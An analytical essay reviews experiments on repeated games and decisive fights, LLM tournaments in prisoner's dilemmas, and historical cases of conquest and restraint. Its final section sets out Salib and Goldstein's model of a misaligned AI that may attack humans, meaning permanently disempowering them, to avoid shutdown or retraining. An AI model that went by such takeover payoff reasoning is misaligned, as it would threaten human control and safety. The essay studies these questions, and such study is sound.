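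In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each subject play between 23 and 77 repeated games. Cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience in games where patience could not sustain it. Where patience could sustain cooperation, even experienced subjects often failed to reach it. This is consistent with theory, in which mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor δ.

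People seem to cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. Dal Bó describes an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which people cooperated 55 per cent of the time when they had a 0.9 chance of meeting the same partner again, but only 6 per cent when they got a new partner at random after every round. In theory, strangers can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium if everyone punishes everyone for a single offence, but these subjects hardly managed it.

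### A settlement or a coin toss

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) used Dal Bó's matching procedure and continuation probabilities for a game in which one fight settles the contest for good. They tested 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students competed for a prize of 100 points a round, and each paid a fee of 30, which stood for the cost of arms. They then chose between "split" and "flip". The instructions didn't mention war or weapons.

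If both chose to split, each got half the prize minus the fee, or 20 points, in every round. If either chose to flip, a fight destroyed 30 points of the first round's prize, and the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in that round and the whole 100 in every later one, with no more fees. The loser lost 30 points and got nothing afterwards. The students chose once, before the first round, and their choice held for the rest of the match.

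| Chance of another round | Average total per player, if both split | Average total per player, if either flips | Students who chose to flip | Matches in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Settlements became much rarer when the future mattered more. The drop was larger than one might expect from the players' individual choices, because a fight started if even one player switched from settling to fighting.

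The effect is the opposite of Dal Bó's because in a prisoner's dilemma the victim can retaliate in later rounds, whereas here the loser can't, and the winner enjoys the prize in those rounds without paying for arms. A fight costs the pair 30 points once, while peace costs them 60 points in fees in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so a fight is better on average if 60δ/(1 − δ) > 30, or δ > 1/3.

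The difference between the single-round game and each of the longer ones was highly significant. The difference between 0.5 and 0.75 was not, except in one session, where the students worked up from the single-round game and the share choosing to flip rose from 51 to 73 per cent. In a session that started with the longest games, the shares were 59 and 57 per cent. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the order may have affected what students learned, or that the first group may have been more cautious.

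Of the 72 students, 39 followed the predicted pattern, flipping more often in both of the longer games than in the single-round game. Five never flipped and three always did. A questionnaire asked whether they had become more likely to flip as the chance of another round rose, and why. Of the 52 who said yes and gave a reason, 35 had followed the predicted pattern, compared with 4 of the other 20. Students who understood the game therefore seem to have followed its incentives, although they answered the question after playing and it may have been leading.

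The two players' interests were unusually well aligned, because with a δ of 0.5 or 0.75, flipping raised the average totals of both. If a student expected his partner to flip, his own choice made no difference, since the fight would happen anyway. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise when a decisive fight is the better gamble for both sides, but not that they would attack a neighbour who would do better in peace, which is the choice a dominant party faces.

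The students also couldn't disarm. A pair who trusted each other might have stopped paying for arms and kept the full 50 points each, but the fee was compulsory, and with only a single choice they couldn't have punished a breach. McBride and Skaperdas accept that the threat of later punishment might sustain such trust, but think it is often too hard to achieve and that people may need courts or other institutions to enforce agreements about arms. They add that a longer future makes these institutions more worth building. Patience could therefore help peace indirectly, even where it makes fighting more attractive in the meantime.

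With a fixed fee, the experiment may actually understate the danger. When the rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's model can choose how much to arm, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the arms, each spends

(Y/4) × [φ + δ/(1 − δ)]

in every round, where Y is the prize and φ is the part of it that survives a fight. With the experiment's figures of Y = 100 and φ = 0.7, this is 30 points at δ = 1/3, the same as the students' fee. At δ = 0.75 it is 92.5 points, so each side would spend nearly the whole value of the prize on arms. A longer future makes an armed peace more expensive in each round as well as making it last longer.

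### A rival who is about to grow stronger

In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, students who fought saved money on arms. Tingley's earlier experiment in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) did not include this motive, so a fight only wasted resources. His game follows Fearon's model, in which a declining side has to bargain with a rising one.

Player A proposes how to divide a prize worth 1, and player B accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, each player pays 0.2 and a lottery gives one of them the whole prize in that round and all later ones. A's chance of winning the lottery is 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round on.

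With δ at 0.7, B should reject any first offer, even one of the entire prize. Rejecting it is worth 0.7/0.3 − 0.2, or 2.13, to him on average. If he accepts the entire prize, he gets 1 now, but A will then be strong enough to leave him only 0.24 in each later round, for a total of 1.56. With δ at 0.3, he expects fewer of those later rounds, so an offer of 0.73 is just enough for him to accept.

Tingley had 36 subjects in each condition. They played in groups of twelve, so each met eleven different partners, and then they went through the whole set of partners again. These are the shares of first-round offers that they rejected:

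| | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

For offers of every size, the longer future made a difference only the second time through, and the evidence for that was weak (p = 0.08, one-sided test). Over both times together, subjects rejected 58 per cent of offers at the higher δ and 53 per cent at the lower, but the difference was not significant.

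Comparing only generous offers is more informative and gives a much clearer result. When δ was 0.3, player A offered an average of only 0.56 the first time through and 0.63 the second, so B often had good reason to refuse regardless of what might happen later. Subjects in both conditions almost always rejected offers of less than half. Among offers of 0.7 or more, they were considerably more likely to choose the lottery when the future was longer, both times through.

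Behaviour was still far from the theory, in which B would reject every offer at the higher δ and A would always offer enough for B to accept at the lower one. Subjects moved closer to it as they gained experience. Tingley also ran the longer game with students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games that covered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Those who had heard the lecture made higher offers. They also seemed about 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Either way, they don't seem to have simply applied the lesson that people who will meet again should cooperate.

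Tingley's result fills part of the gap that McBride and Skaperdas left. Rejecting an offer always cost the pair 0.4 and saved them nothing, and a generous player A would have preferred to settle. Subjects still chose to fight more often when more of the future depended on it. But they fought because they were going to become weaker, so the experiment provides little evidence about a party that is strong and expects to stay strong.

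### When arms add to the destruction

In McBride and Skaperdas's game, a fight destroys 30 points however heavily the two sides have armed. The economist Peter Leeson and his co-authors object that this makes a fist fight as destructive as one with tanks. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014) let destruction grow with the amount of arms. Heavier arming still reduces what the two sides gain from peace, but it also makes war more destructive, and the two effects can cancel out.

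In one experiment with 108 students at George Mason University, two students competed for a prize of 100 a round, with a 0.75 chance of another round each time. Each first bought up to five units of arms and then saw how many the other had bought. If both chose to cooperate, they divided the prize in proportion to their arms, but they had to pay for those arms again in every round. If either chose conflict, a lottery weighted by their arms picked a permanent winner, and neither had to pay for arms again.

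In one version, each unit of arms cost 10 and, if there was a conflict, permanently reduced the prize by 10. A pair can expect three rounds after the first, so maintaining one unit in peace costs them another 30. In a conflict, the same unit destroys 10 in each of the four rounds, or 40 in total, so peace is better however many units they have bought. In another version, conflict destroyed 10 a round however many arms the pair had. That comes to 40 over four rounds, while maintaining two units in peace costs 60, so conflict is better once the pair have bought two or more.

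Smith and colleagues also ran both versions with arms at 30 a unit. Peace then costs 90 for each unit after the first round, and conflict is better under either rule about damage. The students chose conflict this often:

| | arms cost 10 a unit | arms cost 30 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Damage grows with arms** | 37.5% | 55% |
| **Damage is fixed** | 72.4% | 70% |

When arms were cheap, linking damage to arms cut the share of choices for conflict roughly in half and more than doubled the share choosing to cooperate, from 27.6 to 62.5 per cent. Smith and colleagues describe this as an increase in cooperation of nearly a third, meaning about 32 percentage points.

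The experiment doesn't quite isolate the link, however, because it also changed how destructive conflict was. Students in the linked version with cheap arms bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed about 60 per cent of the prize, compared with 10 per cent in the fixed version. They may have avoided conflict simply because it was six times as destructive. Testing this would require a version with a fixed loss of 60 per cent. The relation between arms and choices supports the theory better. When damage was linked to arms, students who armed more were no more likely to choose conflict, as the two effects of arming should cancel out. When damage was fixed, students who armed more chose conflict more often, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

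Cheaper arms also seem to have made conflict less common where the damage from fighting was linked to arms. The students bought more arms at the lower price, which made fighting costlier, and they could more easily afford to stay armed without fighting. But the rules of the experiment may have exaggerated the difference. Smith and colleagues raised any negative earnings from a match to zero, which happened in about 30 per cent of cases with expensive arms. Students who knew they couldn't lose money on a match had less reason to avoid risks.

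Since the chance of another round was always 0.75, the experiment doesn't show whether a longer future would still have encouraged fighting. It shouldn't in the linked version with cheap arms. If a match lasts n rounds, one unit of arms costs 10(n − 1) to keep up after the first round and destroys 10n in a conflict, so peace remains the better option however large n is. This depends on the damage being permanent. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, the prize is fully restored by the second round, so the one-off loss from fighting matters less when the future is long. The damage from war is presumably partly permanent, since people can rebuild a town in a decade or so but can't replace the dead.

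Leeson's objection therefore applies best to rivals who can win only by destroying much of what they are fighting over. It applies much less to an attacker who can take the prize intact, for example by disabling the owner's defences without destructive weapons.

### Small stakes and losers who come back

A student who lost a fight in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment lost 75 cents, or half that in the session with the lower exchange rate. At a δ of 0.75, flipping a coin instead of splitting raised a student's expected earnings by less than two dollars. The experimenters also gave each student some points at the start so that losses would not bankrupt anyone. People who would toss a coin for these sums might not do so for something as valuable as a farm.

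Attitudes to risk could matter a great deal at higher stakes. With δ at 0.75, the winner of a fight could expect 340 points in total and the loser lost 30, whereas each could expect 80 by splitting. Fighting therefore yielded much more on average, but an attacker in a real decisive contest may lose everything, and most people would want much better odds before risking that. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how readily evenly matched rivals would fight a decisive contest.

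A dominant party has much less reason to be cautious, because it runs little risk of losing. McBride and Skaperdas gave each side an even chance of winning, and the declining player in Tingley's experiment had a 70 per cent chance. Neither experiment shows what people do when they are almost certain to win.

Elimination was also temporary. Losers earned nothing for the rest of a match, which might last a few minutes, and then met a new partner on equal terms. They left no dependants, and nobody had to watch them suffer. Because partners rotated, nobody could earn a bad reputation or face an alliance of bystanders. Neutral labels such as "split" and "flip", or "Option A" and "Option B", help to isolate the incentives, but they also remove any reminder that people think it wrong to rob or kill their neighbours. Someone who flips for points may be unwilling to attack a person, even if the payoffs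 are the same.

Tingley suggests running the same game with military officers, who might have more experience of shifts in power, and with labels that assign the players to different ethnic groups. He sees no clear reason why people other than students would respond to a longer future in the opposite way. He seems right about the direction of the effect, but 66 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often people would choose a decisive fight outside the laboratory.

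### Language models in prisoner's dilemmas

Researchers have begun to run similar games with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 that the farmers faced. Most tournaments had 24 players. Twenty each followed one of ten fixed strategies, such as tit for tat or permanent retaliation, and the other four were two copies of a Google model and two of an OpenAI model.

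Before each move, a language model received the payoffs, the history of the match, and the chance that each round would be the last. The instructions told it to maximise its total score and to give its reasons before choosing. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other player, and then strategies with above-average scores gained copies while the others lost them. Altogether the models made almost 32,000 moves and gave a written reason for each.

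The farmers' threshold of 0.5 applies here too, so patience can sustain steady cooperation only if the chance that a round is the last is no more than 50 per cent. These are the cooperation rates of the more advanced pair of models:

| Chance that each round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

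Google's model cooperated a little less when the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, and almost stopped cooperating when it rose to 75 per cent. OpenAI's model cooperated most at 75 per cent. Two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, differed in the same way, but less sharply. When the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63 to 47 per cent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80 per cent.

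When each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves are opening moves. GPT-4o mini's high cooperation rate means that it nearly always opened by cooperating, and most matches ended before it could respond to its opponent. Gemini's low rate means that it nearly always opened by defecting. It could hardly have reached 85 per cent cooperation in the longer games without opening far more cooperatively, so the stated chance of ending must have influenced it.

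Payne and Alloui-Cros regard this as strategic reasoning rather than recall from training data, partly because the random endings and unfamiliar opponents make the best strategy hard to look up. That argument is more convincing for the long matches than for the very short ones. Many textbooks explain that a rational player defects in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and a model that had learned this rule would behave much as Gemini did.

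Gemini's moves change when the odds of the match ending change, and this is better evidence that the odds matter to it than the reasons it writes. In one match with a 25 per cent chance of ending, it gave that chance as a reason to go for points in the short term. This isn't a strong reason, since patient players can still sustain cooperation at 25 per cent. A model's explanation may also fail to reflect what led to its choice.

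Defecting sometimes lowered Gemini's score. Against the strategy that never cooperates again once its opponent defects, with a 10 per cent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in only 70 per cent of its moves and scored about 22 points a match. Cooperating throughout would have scored about 29 in a match of average length. In another tournament with the same chance of ending, Gemini and GPT-4o mini played mostly against each other, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and a strategy that tried to infer its opponent's type. All three language models cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time in that tournament.

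In the tournament with the very short matches, copies of Gemini spread from 2 of the 24 places to 16, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. The researchers' rule for copying successful strategies removed GPT-4o mini between phases. Neither model could choose to eliminate the other, since the instructions for each move covered only the current match. Their average scores per move were close, at 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini, so the rule turned a small difference in score into the complete removal of GPT-4o mini.

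Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small, cheap models that their makers have since replaced. Two models given the same instructions behaved very differently, which may well be due to differences in training, so neither is a reliable guide to how language models in general would play. Because the models were told to maximise their score, it is also hard to tell whether a model that defects does so from any disposition of its own.

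The tournaments also lacked a decisive contest. Chance ended each match for both players at once, and neither model could eliminate its opponent and go on collecting the proceeds. McBride and Skaperdas's game could offer a language model that choice with little change. A fuller test would also make one side nearly certain to win and the other better off under peace, so that a model could not justify an attack as good for both sides.

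## Historical cases in which one side could take everything

History includes conflicts that no laboratory can reproduce, in which the attacker was nearly certain to win and the defeat was permanent. The useful cases are those in which one side could plausibly have won for good, whether or not it took what the other held. Conquests are easier to find than occasions when a strong neighbour left a weak one alone, and nobody has a full list of either. We therefore can't estimate from a few famous cases how often the strong hold back, but we can learn from them what a strong party stood to lose by taking everything.

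### Treaties and battles in North America

European settlers came to North America with royal charters to land where Indian tribes already lived. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney asked why the two sides mostly bought and sold land at first and mostly fought over it later. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, each side in their model decides whether to press its claim. If both do, they can either trade or fight.

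From the founding of the United States until about 1830, Americans and Indians signed treaties often and fought few battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* shows a similar pattern, with far more treaties than battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840 and more battles than treaties over the next three decades. According to the Independent Institute, Americans had paid about $800 million for Indian land by the twentieth century.

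Anderson and McChesney's explanation depends largely on who paid for the fighting. At first, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. A standing army let them pass most of the cost to taxpayers elsewhere. The American Conservative points out that the army also created officers whose careers and budgets depended on more fighting.

As an illustration, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 100 to a tribe, and the settlers would win a war four times in five. A war would cost the settlers 30 and the tribe 10. Fighting is then worth 80 − 30 = 50 to the settlers, so they will pay up to 100 − 50 = 50 for the land. Fighting is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to the tribe, so it will sell for anything above 10. If an army bears 25 of the settlers' costs, fighting is worth 75 to them and they will pay at most 25. The two sides can still agree on a sale,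 but the tribe gets a lower price.

Now suppose the tribe overestimates its chances and thinks it would win two times in five. It will then ask for at least 40 − 10 = 30. Settlers who had to pay for their own war would accept, but settlers backed by an army would rather fight. The army therefore makes war more likely even if the tribe misjudges its chances no more than before.

There is some evidence that the federal government used its military superiority to pay the tribes less for land. Wood (1992) reached this conclusion in *The elasticity of force* by using their treaties to test a theory of force in negotiations. A treaty is therefore poor evidence that the stronger side respected the weaker side's property, since the weaker side may have signed only because it expected to lose a war.

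The army's effect on the number of battles is harder to establish. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative dates it to the years after the Civil War, and the United States had a small regular army well before either. Over the same decades, settlers also became far more numerous and moved onto the plains, where tribes followed the bison. It was less clear there who held which land, and unclear claims make land harder to buy regardless of who pays for the soldiers.

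### The Cherokees

The removal of the Cherokees would count as a treaty in a tally of treaties and battles. In the 1820s the Cherokees lived in Georgia and the neighbouring states, on land that treaties with the federal government had guaranteed to them. They had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper.

Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, says the removal of the Cherokees departed from Thomas Jefferson's policy. Jefferson wanted the tribes to replace hunting with modern farming, which he thought would reduce their need for land and let them give up most of it without harm. The Cherokees largely did as he hoped. Guive thinks Andrew Jackson's administration abandoned the policy because of racist ideology and a lack of police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. But Jefferson also expected the tribes to lose most of their land, so his policy was a slower and less violent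 way of taking it.

Congress narrowly passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but neither Georgia nor President Jackson acted on the ruling. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed away all the nation's land in the east for $5 million and territory in the west. The elected Cherokee government protested that the group had no authority to sign, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 people and forced them west, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of them died.

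The Cherokees were once useful allies. They fought beside Jackson against the Creeks in 1814, when Britain and Spain could still arm the southern tribes. Britain withdrew its support after 1815, and Spain handed over Florida in 1821. The Cherokees then had no outside power to turn to, and the Americans in Congress and on the Supreme Court who opposed their removal could not stop it.

Guive argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it made other tribes trust American promises less and so prolonged the costly Indian Wars. This is plausible, but Guive gives no evidence that any particular tribe fought because of the Cherokees' removal. The war against the Seminoles in Florida shows that trying to remove a tribe could be expensive. It doesn't show that breaking promises to one was, because it began in December 1835, just before the Cherokee treaty.

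Even if Guive is right, the people who gained were not the ones who bore the consequences. Georgia's settlers got the land, while federal taxpayers paid for the soldiers and any later distrust harmed settlers and troops hundreds of miles to the west. So a country can have good reason to keep its promises even when the citizens who gain by breaking them have no such reason.

### Tasmania

Guive regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly in the taker's interest. Britain founded a colony there in 1803, when the island had perhaps several thousand Aboriginal inhabitants. In the 1820s colonists spread over the grasslands with their sheep, and the two peoples went to war. The Aboriginal side killed about 200 colonists and lost far more. By the early 1830s only a few hundred Aboriginal people were left. The colonial government sent most of them to Flinders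 Island, where many died of disease.

The way the war in Tasmania ended is hard to reconcile with Guive's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal bands out, but they captured only two people. George Augustus Robinson, a builder working for the government, had much more success by travelling with Aboriginal companions and talking to the remaining bands. At the end of 1831 he persuaded the most feared of them to stop fighting. Arthur later regretted that the British had not made a treaty when they first settled the island.

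The Tasmanians could therefore bargain and inflict losses on an attacker, but they had no way to make the British keep a bargain. Once they had put down their weapons and left for Flinders Island, they depended on the government's goodwill, as rebels who disarm often do.

The British government in London was also a bystander of sorts. In 1830 its minister for the colonies warned Arthur that a policy aimed at the extinction of the Aboriginal people would leave a lasting stain on the government. London was months away by ship, however, and the government neither recalled the colonists nor gave the land back. Concern for reputation may have affected how officials treated the survivors, but it did not protect the survivors' property.

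Many Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, so some older accounts are wrong to claim that the Aboriginal people of Tasmania disappeared. Their defeat was still decisive, in that nobody who lost land in the war was ever able to take it back or make the colonists pay for it.

### The Indian princes

Britain left much more untaken in India. After conquering the Punjab in 1849, the East India Company, which governed India on Britain's behalf, could probably have annexed any of the remaining states, and it seemed to be moving towards doing so. The political scientist Fazal (2022) notes in *The Return of Conquest?* that Britain had signed treaties with states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, which many Indian leaders took as recognition of their statehood. But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there, an omission she regards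 as often a prelude to invasion. It annexed all three between 1843 and 1854.

The Company also took over several states whose rulers died without a son, and in 1856 it annexed Awadh on the grounds that its king governed badly. The next year much of northern India rebelled, and several dispossessed rulers joined the rebellion. Many of the princes who still had their thrones helped the British or stayed out of the fighting. In 1858 Queen Victoria announced that Britain wanted no more territory in India and would respect the princes' rights. More than 500 princely states survived until independence in 1947, covering about two-fifths of the subcontinent.

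Here later punishment does seem to have restrained the stronger side. Britain put down the rebellion, but with heavy losses, and its officials concluded that the princes were useful allies as long as they felt secure, but a danger if frightened. The princes also collected taxes and kept order at little expense to the British. In Muthoo's model, a strong player has a similar reason for restraint when he depends on a weaker neighbour's future work.

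The British took away most of the means India's princes had of defending themselves. Fazal says a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By that definition, the princely states died long before 1947, although their rulers kept their palaces and much of their revenue. Guive notes that some royal houses held their lands until 1948.

The princes' treatment after independence shows how much they had relied on British interests. The Indian government persuaded them to give up their states in return for pensions guaranteed in the constitution. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the pensions. By then the princes had no armies and no states to withdraw from the union, so the government could break its promise at little risk.

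### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States and Britain always had to consider rivals while they were taking land in America and India. From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it came closer than any other country has to supremacy over all the others. Its officials also knew that the advantage would shrink, and theory predicts that a declining side may attack while it can.

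Some Americans made that argument. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would let no state it didn't trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a state's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The United States did not do this, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s probably wasn't a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union, so the American decision not to attack is not a clear case of restraint by a party that could have won for good. The American stockpile was 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. The Soviet Union had a large army in the middle of Europe, while the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. Even if American bombs had wrecked Soviet cities, they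 could not have stopped that army from marching west.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or do much to prevent its forces from advancing into Western Europe. In terms of the strong farmer's calculation, the United States had little prospect of winning for good and would probably have lost much of what it wanted to protect.

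Officials also had moral objections. NSC-68, a secret policy paper they prepared for President Truman in April 1950, rejected preventive war on the grounds that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that atomic bombing alone would not force the Soviet leaders to give in. Truman said publicly that September that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

We cannot tell which reason would have been enough by itself. Both statements also came after the monopoly had ended, when an attack had become more dangerous. Before then, American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, so officials may have believed they had more time to decide. The case shows that a large lead in one weapon can fall well short of a decisive advantage, but it is much weaker evidence of how a country with a decisive advantage would behave.

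### Why states stopped losing territory

Data on many states can partly make up for the small number of detailed cases. Fazal finds that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as there are today. At the same rate per state, about one a year would now disappear. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently, but very few have since 1945.

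Conflicts over territory did not become rare in the same way. These figures come from Mark Zacher, a political scientist who studied territorial wars between states, and Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, reprints them. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Period | Territorial conflicts | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
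| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

States fought over territory more often per year after 1945 than in any earlier period, partly because there were more states, but they were much less likely to end up with the territory.

Repeated dealings can't explain this change by themselves, because neighbouring states expected to deal with each other indefinitely before 1945 just as they did afterwards. Trade didn't protect weak states either. Fazal finds that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern states where those powers kept embassies and consulates. The diplomatic missions may have protected their host states, or the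 powers may have sent them only to states they had no plans to conquer.

Third parties explain more. Fazal argues that a norm against conquest became established after the Second World War because the United States, by then much stronger than its allies, saw enforcing it as a way to keep the world stable. In 1991 an American-led alliance drove Iraq out of Kuwait. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani, 2009) used two centuries of treaties to measure the norm's strength. It found that general guarantees of territorial integrity were associated with less conflict over territory, mainly because of pressure from other states that had accepted the norm. Treaties that ruled out only violent gains were associated with more conflict, although states may have been more likely to sign them where they already expected trouble.

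Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, is more sceptical about the norm. Using more complete data, he finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but that attempts to seize parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. A state now tends to seize a small area quickly and then try to avoid a war over it, and it increasingly chooses places with few people and no garrison. States that respected one another's territory for its own sake would leave these places alone too. Altman therefore thinks that states are avoiding war, and that conquest declined because war did, rather than the other way round.

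His later book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, or between one and two a year, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The Economist, also using Altman's data, found that violent attempts to take territory had fallen from about one a year to almost none if small islands and unpopulated areas were left out. The two pictures of the period after 1945 are therefore compatible, because states have largely stopped taking land that others would fight hard to keep but still take land that others might let go.

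Conquest may also have become less worthwhile. Fazal mentions that greater trade lets a country buy what it would once have had to seize. But Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that neither a territory's material value nor its ethnic ties largely explains why some disputes since 1945 have led to attempts to seize land. They suggest that officers often seize land because being seen to do so helps their careers. In Anderson and McChesney's account of the American frontier, the army also had its own reasons to fight, whether or not the country as a whole gained.

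### Who counted as an owner

Third parties protect only those whose losses they regard as an offence. Between 1815 and 1914 European empires conquered much of Africa and Asia, often with great brutality, but Goettlich finds that they took no established colonies from one another. None of the 18 wars between European powers in that period were about colonies, compared with 4 of the 29 in the previous century.

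Portugal and the Netherlands could hardly have defended their large overseas colonies, which Britain's navy could have cut off from Europe. Goettlich attributes the imperial powers' restraint mainly to European law and to a shared belief in "civilisation", which gave Europeans obligations to one another that they did not think they owed to the people they colonised. The imperial powers therefore treated it as an offence to take a colony from another European state, but not to take land from the people who lived there.

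Force probably mattered too. A quarrel in the colonies could have started a war in Europe, and Goettlich examines two occasions when it nearly did. In 1898 French and British expeditions met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and the French withdrew. They were heavily outnumbered, so it is hard to tell how much etiquette influenced their decision. Goettlich's count covers only the European powers, so it excludes the United States, which went to war with Spain in 1898 and took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

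The empires upheld a rule against conquest for a century without extending it to the people whose land they were taking. European owners did not need to fear that conquering an African kingdom would set a precedent for conquering Belgium. This is the most worrying part of the historical record for anyone who hopes that powerful parties will protect the weak in order to protect themselves.

### Ukraine and the norm in 2026

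Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt to conquer an entire internationally recognised state since Iraq invaded Kuwait. Western governments sent weapons to Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia but, unlike the alliance that liberated Kuwait, did not send armies. Fazal points out that Russia is far stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons, and doubts that protecting Ukraine's sovereignty would be worth a third world war. Third-party enforcement is therefore weakest against the most dangerous states.

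The Ukrainians' own resistance did more to stop the conquest. Russian advances slowed throughout 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Putin holds firm on Ukraine demands, offers brief cease-fire*. But in November Vladimir Putin told American envoys that he would not reduce his demands for the four regions Russia had formally annexed but did not fully control. Ukraine and Western governments still considered the annexations illegal.

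A conqueror also has to consider how long a victory will last. About half of the states destroyed by force after 1816 were later restored, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of restoration. The chance of losing the territory again makes an attack less worthwhile, as it does for the strong farmer in the valley. But restoration can take longer than most rulers plan for. Poland did not exist as a state for more than a century.

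The norm against conquest now depends heavily on the United States, which did more than any other country to establish it. In November 2025, The Telegraph's sources said that Washington was prepared to recognise Russian control over Crimea and other occupied territory (relayed in Censor.NET's *US ready to recognise Russia’s control over occupied Ukrainian territories*). President Trump had also threatened to take over Greenland, Canada, Gaza and the Panama Canal. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) argue that such threats undermine a ban on conquest dating from the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928.

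The norm was always unusual in having the strongest state as its main enforcer. That worked well for small states while the United States wanted no more land, and Fazal remarks that Woodrow Wilson found it easier to defend other countries' borders because the United States had finished expanding. If an American government took Greenland by force, other countries could refuse to recognise the conquest and cut their trade and military ties, but they would have little hope of driving the Americans out the way the alliance of 1991 drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

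## Models of trade between humans and AI that either side can end by attacking

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that the law should let powerful AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, because an AI that profits from trading with people has less reason to overthrow them. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, hope that being useful could protect people, much as Britain left the Indian princes on their thrones partly because they were useful to it. They present what they believe is the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between humans and AI systems with human-level abilities.

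The AI in Salib and Goldstein's model pursues long-term goals, anticipates what others will do, and is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones people want it to have. They distinguish three levels of power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, such as GPT-4, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity, which is close to what Bostrom means by a decisive strategic advantage. A moderate-power AI has roughly human abilities and might either win or lose a conflict with people. The model is about moderate-power AI, because law can do little to restrain an AI strong enough to ignore it and is hardly needed for one that people already control.

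### A single attack

Humans and the AI each choose between attacking and ignoring the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs, with the human side's first, are these:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
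| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

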